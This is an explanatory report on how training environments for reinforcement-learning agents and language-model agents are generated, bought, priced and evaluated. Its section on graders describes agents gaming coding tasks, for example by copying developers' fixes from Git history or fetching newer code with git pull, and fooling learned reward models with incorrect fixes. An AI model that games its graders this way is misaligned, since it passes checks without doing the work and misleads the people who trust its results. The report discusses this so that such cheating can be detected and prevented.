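*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure how many levels an agent needs to generalize. A character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only reward.

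The level generator starts from a seed, a number that determines every later random choice. It first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always produces the same level, so the researchers could train an agent on one list of seeds and test it on different seeds.

In "Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning", agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels of the game CoinRun. Another agent trained on an unlimited supply and saw about 2 million levels. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The only reward is for reaching the coin at the end of a level, so an agent's score is equivalent to the percentage of levels it completed.

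| Training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, the deeper network completed almost all of them but only two thirds of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the gap had nearly closed. This is an unusually clear case of environments as the bottleneck, because the amount of practice, the algorithm and the network were held constant as the number of levels increased. The choice of network also mattered. With 4,000 levels, the deeper network scored 17 points higher on new levels than the three-layer network from DeepMind's 2015 Atari work.

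Agents needed more levels in other games. An agent trained on 1,000 randomly generated mazes solved 68% of new ones, while one trained on about 64,000 solved 98%. Across Procgen's 16 games, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

In several games, agents trained on more levels also did better on those levels, even though they spent less time on each one. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as an unplanned curriculum.

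Once somebody has written a level generator for a game, that game no longer has a shortage of levels, and making more takes almost no computation. Procgen's games run at thousands of steps a second on one processor core, and a standard training run takes about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

### POET: courses and walkers that develop together

A random generator does not adjust to what the agent can already do. Automatic domain randomisation made this adjustment for OpenAI's robot hand by widening a few numerical ranges as the policy improved. POET, short for Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, develops many environments at once and trains a separate agent for each.

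In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated two-legged walker crossing obstacle courses. Each course has a short numerical description, with values such as stump height, gap width and ground roughness. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

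POET begins with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It creates new courses by randomly changing the numbers that describe existing ones, using only courses whose walkers score at least 200. Each new course inherits a copy of its parent's walker. POET keeps the course only if that walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, and gives priority to courses that differ most from earlier ones.
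2. It trains each walker on its own course. The training algorithm tries many small random changes to the network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well.
3. At intervals, it tries each walker on the other courses. If a visiting walker beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

One run showed why the third step helps. On flat ground, a walker had learned to move without fully standing up. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept stumbling, and eventually learned to stand up and jump over them. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

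The researchers took several hard courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same algorithm. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6. These walkers learned to stop in front of dangerous obstacles because a fall lost them 100 points. The researchers also tried a conventional curriculum that gradually changed flat ground into the target course. It often worked for the easiest targets but failed on the harder ones, even with as much computation as POET had used to solve them. When the researchers switched off the third step, POET produced no courses in the hardest category.

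These comparisons somewhat favour POET because every target was a course it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee a solution to a course specified in advance. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, for a fairly simple two-dimensional walker.

### PAIRED: rewarding the designer with regret

POET relies on score limits that people chose for one walker. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) instead trained a neural network to design the environments. In their main experiment, the designer places a starting point, a goal and some blocks on a grid, and the learner has to reach the goal.

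The difficulty is deciding what to reward the designer for. If it earns reward whenever the learner fails, it can simply wall off the goal. The researchers' method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same maze, and rewards the designer with

regret = U(second agent) − U(learner),

where U is the total discounted reward an agent collects in the maze. The designer and the second agent both train to increase this number, and the learner trains to reduce it.

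Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent earns 1 minus 0.01 per step if it reaches the goal and 0 if it fails. The last column shows what a designer would earn if its reward were the negative of the learner's score.

| Maze | Second agent | Learner | Regret | Minus the learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both agents solve it in 10 steps | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
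| Only the second agent solves it, in 20 steps | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only the second agent solves it, in 60 steps | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

A designer gets no regret from an impossible maze, because the second agent fails too. Under the rule in the last column, an impossible maze is as good as any other and is the surest way to make the learner fail. Regret is highest for the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the learner can't. Once the learner also solves that maze in 20 steps, its regret falls to 0 and the designer has to find a harder one. SPADE, a more recent method, uses regret the same way to choose tasks for language models.

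Regret is the gap between the learner's score and the best possible score, which PAIRED approximates with the second agent's score. If a maze has a solution that neither agent can find, PAIRED therefore treats it as impossible. Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches a point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the learner's worst-case regret is as small as possible. However, training three networks against one another may never reach such a point.

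PAIRED's mazes grew more complex as the learner improved. The researchers tested learners on mazes designed by people, with ten attempts for each of five training runs.

| Training method | Success in "Labyrinth" | Success in "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Designer rewarded for the learner's failures | 10% | 0% |
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |

Randomly placed blocks rarely form anything like a corridor, so those learners had little practice at following one. PAIRED's learners still failed most of the time. Dennis and colleagues also argue that POET wastes computation, because it tests agents in many new courses and then discards most of the courses. They didn't run POET, since much of it is specific to the walker, so their experiments don't show which method is better.

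### XLand: generating the goal as well as the level

CoinRun, POET and PAIRED vary the layout, but the agent's goal is always to reach the other end or a marked square. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a three-dimensional world from DeepMind in which a program also generates the game's rules.

An XLand world has floors at different heights, ramps, and movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Up to three players move around in it. A goal combines simple conditions, such as being near an object, holding it or seeing another player. For example, a player's goal might be

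(hold a purple sphere AND be near a yellow sphere) OR (see an opponent AND be on the red floor).

The player earns a reward of 1 for every time step in which the goal is true. An episode has 900 steps, or two minutes of play. Hide and seek needs only one condition per player. The seeker earns rewards for seeing the hider, and the hider earns them for staying out of sight.

A world of nine by nine tiles has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts. A goal has up to three alternatives, each combining three conditions from a set of about 200, which allows more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games. The agent trained on only 700,000 games. DeepMind kept the test games and worlds out of training.

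Most random combinations would teach an agent little, because they are too easy or too hard for it. Before using a task, DeepMind had the agent attempt it ten times and had a player that acts at random attempt it ten times. The task then had to pass three checks. With one set of thresholds that Stooke and colleagues give as examples, they are:

- The random player's average score is below 5 out of 900.
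- The agent beats the random player by more than 2 points in all ten attempts.
- The agent never scores above 450.

The agent must therefore already be able to do something useful in the task but have plenty of room to improve. DeepMind trained several agents at once with different thresholds. From time to time, it replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one and slightly altered the copy's thresholds.

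The researchers trained agents for 20 billion steps with and without this filter. Without it, performance was about 65% lower on a measure that emphasises the games that are hardest for the agent. Both agents had the same enormous supply of tasks, so most of that supply was of little use without a way to select the right ones.

In the first stages of training, agents also needed a special reward, which they earned for making their goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. This kept them moving objects instead of leaving everything alone once they had succeeded. With neither the filter nor this reward, agents starting from scratch learned nothing useful.

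### What the XLand agents did in unfamiliar games

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. DeepMind examined the rest and found them impossible for people too, for example because they required making an opponent pick something up. One successful time step is enough to earn some reward, so the agent's average of 585 points out of 900 on 42 tasks designed by people is a better indication of its skill.

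These tasks included capture the flag, which the agent had never played. It usually took the cube from its opponent's base and returned to its own base. In one test it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation the level generator never produced in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it. In another test it rearranged three cubes for most of a minute until they happened to satisfy the goal. The researchers picked these examples because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how often the agent succeeded this way.

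The agent also missed some simple solutions. In a version of rock-paper-scissors played with coloured spheres, it faced an opponent that always tried to get the yellow one. The agent could have won by picking up the purple sphere, but it never did so deliberately and instead stole the yellow one.

Further training on a new task for 100 million steps, or about half an hour, often produced large gains, while training from scratch on the same task often failed completely. OpenAI had hoped to get this kind of transfer from Universe, although these tasks all shared the same physics, objects and controls.

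*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a later DeepMind agent that learns a task by playing it several times and remembering what happened. On 30 new tasks designed by hand, both AdA and people improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as steeply, especially over the first few trials. AdA had already practised on a vast number of related tasks. Such practice can produce a fast learner, but it doesn't make the whole process as efficient as human learning.

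### Objections to the cost

Each XLand agent used eight of Google's specialised chips and played about 50,000 steps a second, so one day of training amounted to about 18 years of play.

A researcher who had worked on smaller randomised environments objected at the time that this approach would be far too expensive to extend to the real world. It would require ever more realistic simulators, and even for the narrow task of driving, large teams had needed years to build ones good enough to train on. Tuning the distribution of tasks also takes a lot of effort. The researcher's other objection was that the agents had to learn everything about the world from scratch. The researcher suggested starting from a pretrained model and giving the goals in ordinary language.

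Both objections have held up. Computer-using agents and many robots now start from pretrained models, and simulators still handle towels and cables badly. Varied practice made XLand's agents more general, but both objections suggest it was an inefficient way to acquire knowledge that was available elsewhere.

### Using environments to discover a learning algorithm

Varied environments can also help researchers find better learning algorithms. People designed the update rules in DQN and PPO. In 2025, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described DiscoRL in *Nature*. This method learns the update rule itself. Many agents train with a candidate rule in different environments, and DiscoRL adjusts the rule so that agents using it earn more reward.

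Disco57 is a reinforcement learning rule discovered using the 57 standard Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper, it beat earlier hand-designed rules on Atari and also worked on benchmarks not used to discover it, including Procgen and the dungeon game NetHack. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more diverse set of 103 environments and was stronger still. On its project page, *disco rl*, Google DeepMind concludes that automated methods that scale with data and computing power may come to lead the design of such algorithms.

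Disco103 used more environments, and more varied ones, so we can't tell from this comparison alone which difference mattered. The comparison does suggest a use for extra environments that Atari researchers didn't have in the 2010s, when they normally trained a separate network for each game. Each additional game gives DiscoRL evidence about whether a rule works in general.

### Where the generated space ends

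A generator can produce endless variations, but only of the elements its designers built into it. The 2018 arcade-game study found that training on generated levels could prevent agents from overfitting to particular levels but still leave them overfitted to the kind of level the generator tends to produce.

POET ran into this limit. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) counted the new courses that POET created and went on to solve, excluding any that were too easy or too hard for all the earlier walkers. The count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds. The original courses could vary only in a few features, such as stumps, gaps and roughness, and POET was running out of new combinations.

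The researchers then used a small neural network to generate the terrain, which allowed almost any shape. They could no longer compare courses by a few numbers, so they ranked all the walkers by their scores on each course and counted a course as novel if the ranking was unusual. With these and other changes, the system was still producing and solving new courses after 60,000 rounds. Wang and colleagues still expect it to run out of new courses eventually, because a walker with that body can physically cross only a limited range of them.

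XLand is vastly larger, but some goals still fall outside it. One example is to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere while standing on either the red or the blue floor. Written in XLand's format, this goal becomes four alternatives, one for each combination of sphere and floor, and DeepMind's generator allowed at most three. Changing one number would fix that. Teaching an agent to answer an email would require much more work, because XLand has no text to read and no keyboard to use.

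## Language-model agents: building and buying more environments

An agent practising office work needs things that XLand's generator could not supply, such as an inbox, documents that refer to one another sensibly, and a grader that can distinguish good work from bad. AI companies build some of these environments themselves and buy others from a growing number of suppliers. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for their January 2026 account of this market. Mathematics and coding tasks had come first, and the interviewees now saw growing demand for simulated office work.

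### A coding task and an office task

A coding task usually starts from a bug that somebody has already fixed. The container holds the project's files as they were before the fix, along with the versions of Python and other software it needs. The prompt is the bug report, and the agent's tools are a terminal and a file editor. The grader runs the project's tests. The agent succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

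Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) released 2,438 tasks of this kind in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. In the average task, the project has about 340,000 lines of code, the developers' own fix edits 70 lines, and the grader runs about 760 tests, ten of which must go from failing to passing.

*Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes an office task from Halluminate, a start-up that builds environments for financial work. The agent has to mark up a statement of work, a document that sets out what a contractor will do. The task includes 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads, and notes from four meetings. The terms of the deal change along the way, so the agent has to find the latest instructions without altering provisions that should stay the same. The task is one of 88 in a benchmark that deal professionals wrote from anonymised private-equity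 transactions. In August 2026, the best of seven leading models averaged 51%.

The coding task comes with a grader because the project's developers had already written tests. A statement of work does not come with tests, so an expert has to decide in advance which changes the finished document must contain, and the grader has to accept any reasonable wording of them. Some office tasks are easier to check. If an agent has to build a pivot table in an imitation of Excel, a program can compare the result with a reference table.

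Software for agents to practise on is therefore much easier to find than tasks with trustworthy graders. In 2016, Universe likewise had plenty of programs but few sound rewards.

### Prices, and the bill for computing

Barber and Denain's interviewees broadly agreed on the price of a task. The price of an imitation application depends on how faithful it is.

| What a lab buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
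| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Imitation of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed imitation of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel, who report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of such sites to develop ChatGPT Agent. The Slack figure comes from a single interviewee. Labs pay four to five times as much for an environment if the supplier agrees not to sell it to anyone else. A lab can reuse an imitation application for later models, but it also needs tasks for the application. Three hundred tasks at $1,000 each would cost $300,000, as much as the imitation of Slack.

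Barber and Denain also cite an estimate from Mechanize, a start-up that builds coding environments, that labs spend about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. A lab that buys a faulty $200 task to save money can therefore waste far more on computing than it saved.

Labs spend much less on environments than on computing. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments, spread evenly over the year, it spent about 6 cents on them for every dollar of computing. Environments are probably a larger share of training costs alone, because the computing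 bill likely includes the cost of serving customers. Computing will remain the larger expense. Anthropic's longer-term plans include spending up to $567 billion on it, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

Environments could be scarce even though they take a small share of the budget, because labs may be unable to find more good ones to buy. One founder told Barber and Denain that the company could earn more if it could produce more tasks at the required quality.

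Suppliers have multiplied. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, most of them with fewer than 20 employees. By October, Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that the company had nine employees, annualized revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, and four of the five top American closed-model labs as customers. Scale AI, an older data supplier, said in February that nearly half of its new data projects involved reinforcement-learning environments.

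Newer suppliers imitate whole workplaces. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes simulated firms with their own code, support tickets, email and Slack threads. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on another company that simulates jobs. These investments are good evidence of demand but weaker evidence that the environments work, since suppliers rarely publish comparisons of models trained with and without them.

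### Experts and old bug fixes

For professional work, labs mostly rely on experts to write tasks. Kourabi and Patel say labs hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through staffing firms. These experts also write reference solutions and specify how to score an attempt, often as a rubric that another language model applies. Software engineers build the environment around the tasks.

Coding tasks are easier to mass-produce because GitHub, a site where developers share code, already holds millions of bug reports and fixes. Pan and colleagues began with 358 Python projects and extracted 64,689 fixes with their bug reports and tests. But they had no working installations of the projects, which can be hard to set up because an old version may need equally old packages and its instructions may be incomplete. They therefore used only 11 projects and set up the software semi-manually, which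 took about 200 hours. They kept a task only if the developers' fix made more tests pass, which left 2,438 tasks.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the procedure. They installed a recent version of each project once, then planted bugs in it. Some bugs came from a language model rewriting a function or undoing a past fix, and others from mechanical changes such as deleting a loop. The researchers also combined several small bugs into larger ones. They ran the project's tests on each candidate and kept it if at least one test that had passed now failed, which was true of about half. A language model can then write a bug report for each bug that was kept.

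This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360 and about 20 hours of work. Tasks from the same project share a container, so the collection takes up 295 gigabytes, compared with 6 terabytes for SWE-Gym's much smaller collection.

Planted bugs may differ from the ones developers make. For each way of planting bugs, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the same number of successful fixes. The model solved 9.2% of a standard benchmark after training on bugs made by undoing past fixes, and 5.7% after training on bugs that a language model was asked to insert. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make planted bugs more realistic by training a model on real fixes in reverse, from correct code to buggy code.

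Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, went back to real fixes and automated the installation. Their system assigns four jobs to language-model agents:

1. One agent searches the project for instructions on installing and testing it.
2. Another writes the recipe for the container.
3. A third writes a grading script, adding new tests where the developers' tests don't cover the bug.
4. The last reads the results, sends errors back for correction, and looks for scripts that report success without running the tests.

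The system accepts a task if the tests fail on the old code and pass once it applies the developers' fix. In about two weeks, 64 machines processed roughly 572,000 proposed code changes and produced 45,320 containers from 12,800 projects, a collection the researchers call OpenSWE.

Building the containers cost $891,000, or about $20 each. Many were poor for training a model. In one task, the bug report specified a check of a commit's full identifier, but checking the first seven characters was enough to pass the test. In another, the report gave the file to change and the text to put in it. Fu and colleagues spent another $576,000 on having a model attempt the tasks and selecting useful attempts, which came from only about 9,000 containers. The total was about $160 per container used, near the bottom of the price range for tasks that people write.

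Other groups have built collections of similar size. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes one drawn from 5,200 projects and criticises SWE-Gym's 11 projects as too narrow. The supply of suitable fixes is still limited because many lack tests or a clear description of the problem. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups partly for their private code.

### Rebuilding finished programs

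Bug fixes are usually small tasks. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025), Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, proposed a source of much longer ones, which they call replication training. A model is given a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new version that behaves identically.

If the original is a command-line tool that encrypts files, the grader runs both versions on the same files with the same settings and compares their outputs. The original program supplies the right answer for any input, so nobody has to judge the style of the code or agree on what a good encryption tool should do. Barnett and colleagues would start with small tools like this one and move on to websites, professional software and games.

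The grader still needs a well-chosen set of inputs. If it never tests an empty file, a copy that handles empty files wrongly can still get full marks. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests takes substantial work and that exact copying is an unusual job for a programmer. They doubt that it would teach a model to manage projects or make plans outside software. But it would give models practice at following long instructions carefully and recovering from their own mistakes.

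### What more environments bought

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, ran one of the clearest tests of whether more environments help a language model. They built 400 small environments by hand, each with one program that generates problems and another that checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list, solving a Sudoku and finding an integral. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For integrals, the program picks a function, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative to integrate.

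Each environment also has a difficulty setting, such as the length of the list. Training starts at the easiest level. When the model solves at least 90% of problems at the hardest level so far, the program adds a harder level and eventually drops the easiest. OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation widened its ranges in a similar way. With a low fixed limit on difficulty, the model eventually solved everything and stopped learning, while with a high limit most problems were too easy or too hard to be useful.

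The researchers trained each of four models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping the rest of the set-up the same. They tested the models on 50 other environments from the same collection. All four did better with more training environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from the variety of environments. This experiment is close to the test described at the start of the report, and the result resembles CoinRun's, except that the researchers added new kinds of problem instead of new levels.

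Zeng and colleagues also used tests built by others. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of training on about 136,000 problems. They then compared further training on their 400 environments with continued training on the old problems.

| Further training | Processor hours | Average gain on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 400 adjustable environments | About 1,100 | 3.37 points |
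| The original problems | 3,600 | 0.49 points |

The six benchmarks cover competition mathematics, programming and logic. The researchers did not design their environments to resemble these benchmarks, though they adapted many of the environments from programming contests. The result is good evidence that this model had run short of useful problems. It is weaker evidence about agents, because the model answered each problem without running code or using other tools, and all four models in the first experiment were small.

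The evidence from software engineering is harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 491 successful attempts from SWE-Gym, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. Scores were still rising when they had used all the successful attempts. But the researchers had plenty of unused tasks and were limited more by the computing power needed to attempt them.

Fu and colleagues also trained by imitation. They had a strong model, GLM-4.7, attempt each task four times and kept the successful attempts from tasks it solved once or twice. This filter suits imitation better than reinforcement learning. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, it has a 92% chance of failing all four attempts, so the filter would discard most of the hard tasks Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted.

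The researchers trained models of two sizes on attempts from OpenSWE, from the older collection SWE-rebench, and from both. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved with the same set of tools.

| Source of training attempts | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

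OpenSWE was a better source than SWE-rebench, especially for the smaller model. The two collections differ in size, variety and quality, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. Adding SWE-rebench to OpenSWE helped the larger model and slightly hurt the smaller one.

Fu and colleagues report that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each doubling added a similar number of points. They saw no sign of levelling off and concluded that more environments would bring further gains. However, one pass over about 13,000 attempts in batches of 128 takes only about 100 steps. The longest runs had around 500 because training passed over the data five times. Some of the trend may therefore come from repetition, and we can't use it to estimate how much another 45,000 containers would add.

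SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug fixes in Python projects, so it closely resembles the training tasks. The larger model improved on mathematics and science tests, which are less similar to those tasks. Its score rose from 60.4% before any fine-tuning to 72.6% afterward on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 20.3% to 25.0% on SciBench, a set of science problems. Imitating GLM-4.7 on other material might also have improved the larger model's reasoning, so we can't credit the whole gain to practice in software environments.

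The benchmark could still distinguish between models of this kind, which scored from 22% to 66% in Fu and colleagues' comparison. It is less suited to comparing the strongest models, because small differences between high scores mean little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already solved 58.2% of the tasks by April 2025, according to Yang and colleagues. Even with perfect grading, a score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and Rajan showed that some of the tests accept wrong fixes.

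### Graders that agents can game

The people Barber and Denain interviewed considered resistance to cheating the most important quality of a task. An agent can cheat at a coding task by looking up the answer in the project's history. To create the task, a builder restores the project to the version before a fix, but Git, which records the history, may still hold the later versions. An agent with a terminal can find the fix there and copy it, which makes every test pass.

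The standard validity check doesn't catch this because it only confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. Deleting the later history would prevent this, but an agent with internet access could still download the current version of the project. Fu and colleagues removed every attempt that used `git pull`, a command that fetches newer changes.

Reinforcement learning can spread such a habit quickly. Suppose 2% of attempts at a hard task fix the bug honestly and another 2% copy the answer. GRPO gives both the same positive advantage. Copying from the history works on every task with the same flaw, while an honest fix depends on the details of one bug. The agent therefore gets more consistent practice at copying, which may well become common faster than honest fixing.

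This makes quality harder to scale than quantity. A lab with twice as many machines can build roughly twice as many containers, but someone still has to find the loopholes by anticipating what an agent might try. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes many rounds of testing. Rajan's results suggested that a stronger model may also need a stricter grader. The interviewees still ranked cheating as a top concern in January 2026, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

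*SWE-RM* (2025) identifies other weaknesses of grading with tests, namely unreliable test suites and sparse rewards, and trains a model to score attempts without running the code. Such a model can give partial credit, but an agent may learn to write incorrect fixes that the model scores highly.

Tasks from human experts need checking too. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and controlling the quality of their work. Contractors may hand in work written by a language model, or tasks that nobody has confirmed are possible. If a model never solves a task, a lab can ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer, but this adds to the cost of the hardest tasks.

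### Whether money and labour are enough

Barnett and colleagues think developers can afford far more environments. They start from DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need almost six years of non-stop work to solve them. A developer that used about 1,000 times as much computation on reinforcement learning, matching the pretraining budget of a leading model, would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks if it repeated them as often as DeepSeek did. They round this to 10,000 years because the method may change. They say several large software products, including the game GTA V, each took a similar amount of human work.

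Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 11 million tasks that would each take a person eight hours. At current prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, writing them would cost roughly $2 billion to $22 billion, though eight-hour tasks probably cost more than average to write. The largest labs could clearly afford the lower figure, but the higher one would rival OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development, which Barber and Denain put at about $19 billion. Barnett and colleagues do not expect people to write all these tasks from scratch, which is why they propose using existing programs.

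Others doubt that human labour can keep up. Li and colleagues argue that building environments by hand takes too many resources and covers too few situations. Tasks also become less useful as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Halluminate's chief executive estimates that the complexity of its environments has to double every six to eight months for them to remain useful to the leading labs. At that rate, complexity would grow 8- to 16-fold in two years. If the work needed for each environment grew as fast, suppliers would have to hire many more people just to maintain their output. Halluminate sells environments, so its estimate calls for some caution.

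The answer depends on how much of the work people have to do themselves. In 2025, Zeng and colleagues tried using leading models to write environments, but the results often had ambiguous instructions, unreliable problem generators or checks that failed on unexpected answers, so the researchers wrote all 400 environments by hand. A few months later, Fu and colleagues used agents to build tens of thousands of working containers. The agents' job was easier because developers had already written the programs, described the bugs and supplied fixes that could be used to check the graders.

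## Language-model agents: simulated environments

The agents that built OpenSWE's containers could install real programs and check their graders against real fixes. Neither is possible for much of the software people use at work. A company's order system, for example, is private, and an agent still learning to issue refunds shouldn't practise on real customers. Developers can instead have a language model produce an imitation of the software.

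*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a language model can simulate an application. The model can write a program that behaves like the application and then runs without the model. Or it can take the application's place, reading each of the agent's actions and predicting what the application would return.

Suppose an agent cancels an order and looks it up twenty steps later. In a simulation backed by a database, the cancellation changes a row, and the lookup reads that row. In a simulation where a language model writes the environment's responses, the order may exist only in the text of the interaction so far, and the model has to take the cancellation into account when it writes the reply. Researchers call a model that predicts an environment's responses a world model.

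### Applications that a model writes

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, had GPT-5 write 1,000 applications, including online shops and financial tools. Despite the title, the environments are ordinary programs. The system builds them in five stages:

1. Starting from 100 popular website names, GPT-5 proposes applications. Filters remove near-duplicates and sites that people mostly read, such as news pages.
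2. It writes ten tasks for each application.
3. It designs a database with everything the tasks require and fills it with invented records.
4. It writes the tools that the agent can call, each of which reads or changes the database.
5. For each task, it writes a check that compares the database before the agent starts with the database after it finishes.

The system runs the generated code and sends any error message back to GPT-5, which gets up to five tries to fix the code. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. GPT-5 fees were about 57 cents per environment, compared with about $20 for each OpenSWE container.

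These inexpensive environments have many faults. Two language models reviewed a sample of 100 environments. The first found bugs in 74% of them and judged that bugs blocked 14% of the tasks, while the second put these figures at 83% and 12%. A grader that only inspects the database can therefore fail an agent because of a bug in the environment. Wang and colleagues had a language model make the final decision after reading both the agent's attempt and the results of the database check. On one benchmark, an agent trained with this combined grader scored 65.9, compared with 60.0 for one trained with the database check alone and 55.5 for one trained with a language model that saw only the attempt.

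They trained models of three sizes with GRPO on 526 of the environments, then tested them on benchmarks that were not used to generate the applications. BFCLv3 tests whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real services such as maps and financial data. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. In the second row, GPT-5 simulated the environment, with the same tasks and tools. EnvScaler is another collection of generated programs.

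| Training | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 plays the environment | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.2 |
| EnvScaler's programs | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model's programs | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

Across three model sizes and three benchmarks, training on the generated programs beat both no further training and training in the GPT-5 simulation in all nine comparisons, though once by only about half a point. This is good evidence that practice in invented applications carries over to other applications. The smallest model got much worse after training on 10 environments, but improved substantially with 100 and further with 526.

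The gains were mostly on easy tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 26.7 points on the BFCLv3 tasks that needed the fewest function calls and by 1.1 points on those that needed the most. Training also penalised badly formatted calls, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting.

### Websites with a known map

A database check can show whether an agent completed a task, but not whether the task is possible. *AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) solved this by designing each website as a finite state machine, which lists every situation the site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another.

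In an imitation shop, a state consists of the current page and a few variables, such as the search text, the chosen size and the contents of the cart. Each action has a condition and an effect. For example, "Add to cart" might require that the shopper has chosen a size and a colour, and it then puts the item in the cart. If the condition isn't met, the state stays the same.

GPT-5.1 writes the state machine and, in a separate step, checks that every goal can be reached. A search program then finds the shortest route to each goal by trying every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on. A coding model builds a working website from the same design. Another program replays each route on the site, clicking the actual buttons, and discards any route that fails. A language model then writes an instruction to match each surviving route, so every task comes with a working solution.

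Wu and colleagues produced 29 websites and 11,663 routes, which averaged 22 steps and cost about 4 cents each. The state machines and websites together cost $109, or less than $4 per site, whereas labs pay about $20,000 for an imitation website. But Wu and colleagues used real sites such as GitHub only as a guide to style and didn't try to copy their exact behaviour, so the two products are not equivalent.

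They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 examples, mostly single steps from the routes, with rewards for matching the recorded action and clicking in the right place. The agent did not explore the sites itself. On nine live websites from the WebVoyager benchmark, its success rate rose from 5.6% to 27.4%. This is a direct test on real applications, although a language model judged success and the researchers left out sites that often blocked the agent. A version trained on only 256 examples reached 17.6%, which suggests that part of the gain came from learning to respond in the required format rather than learning how websites work.

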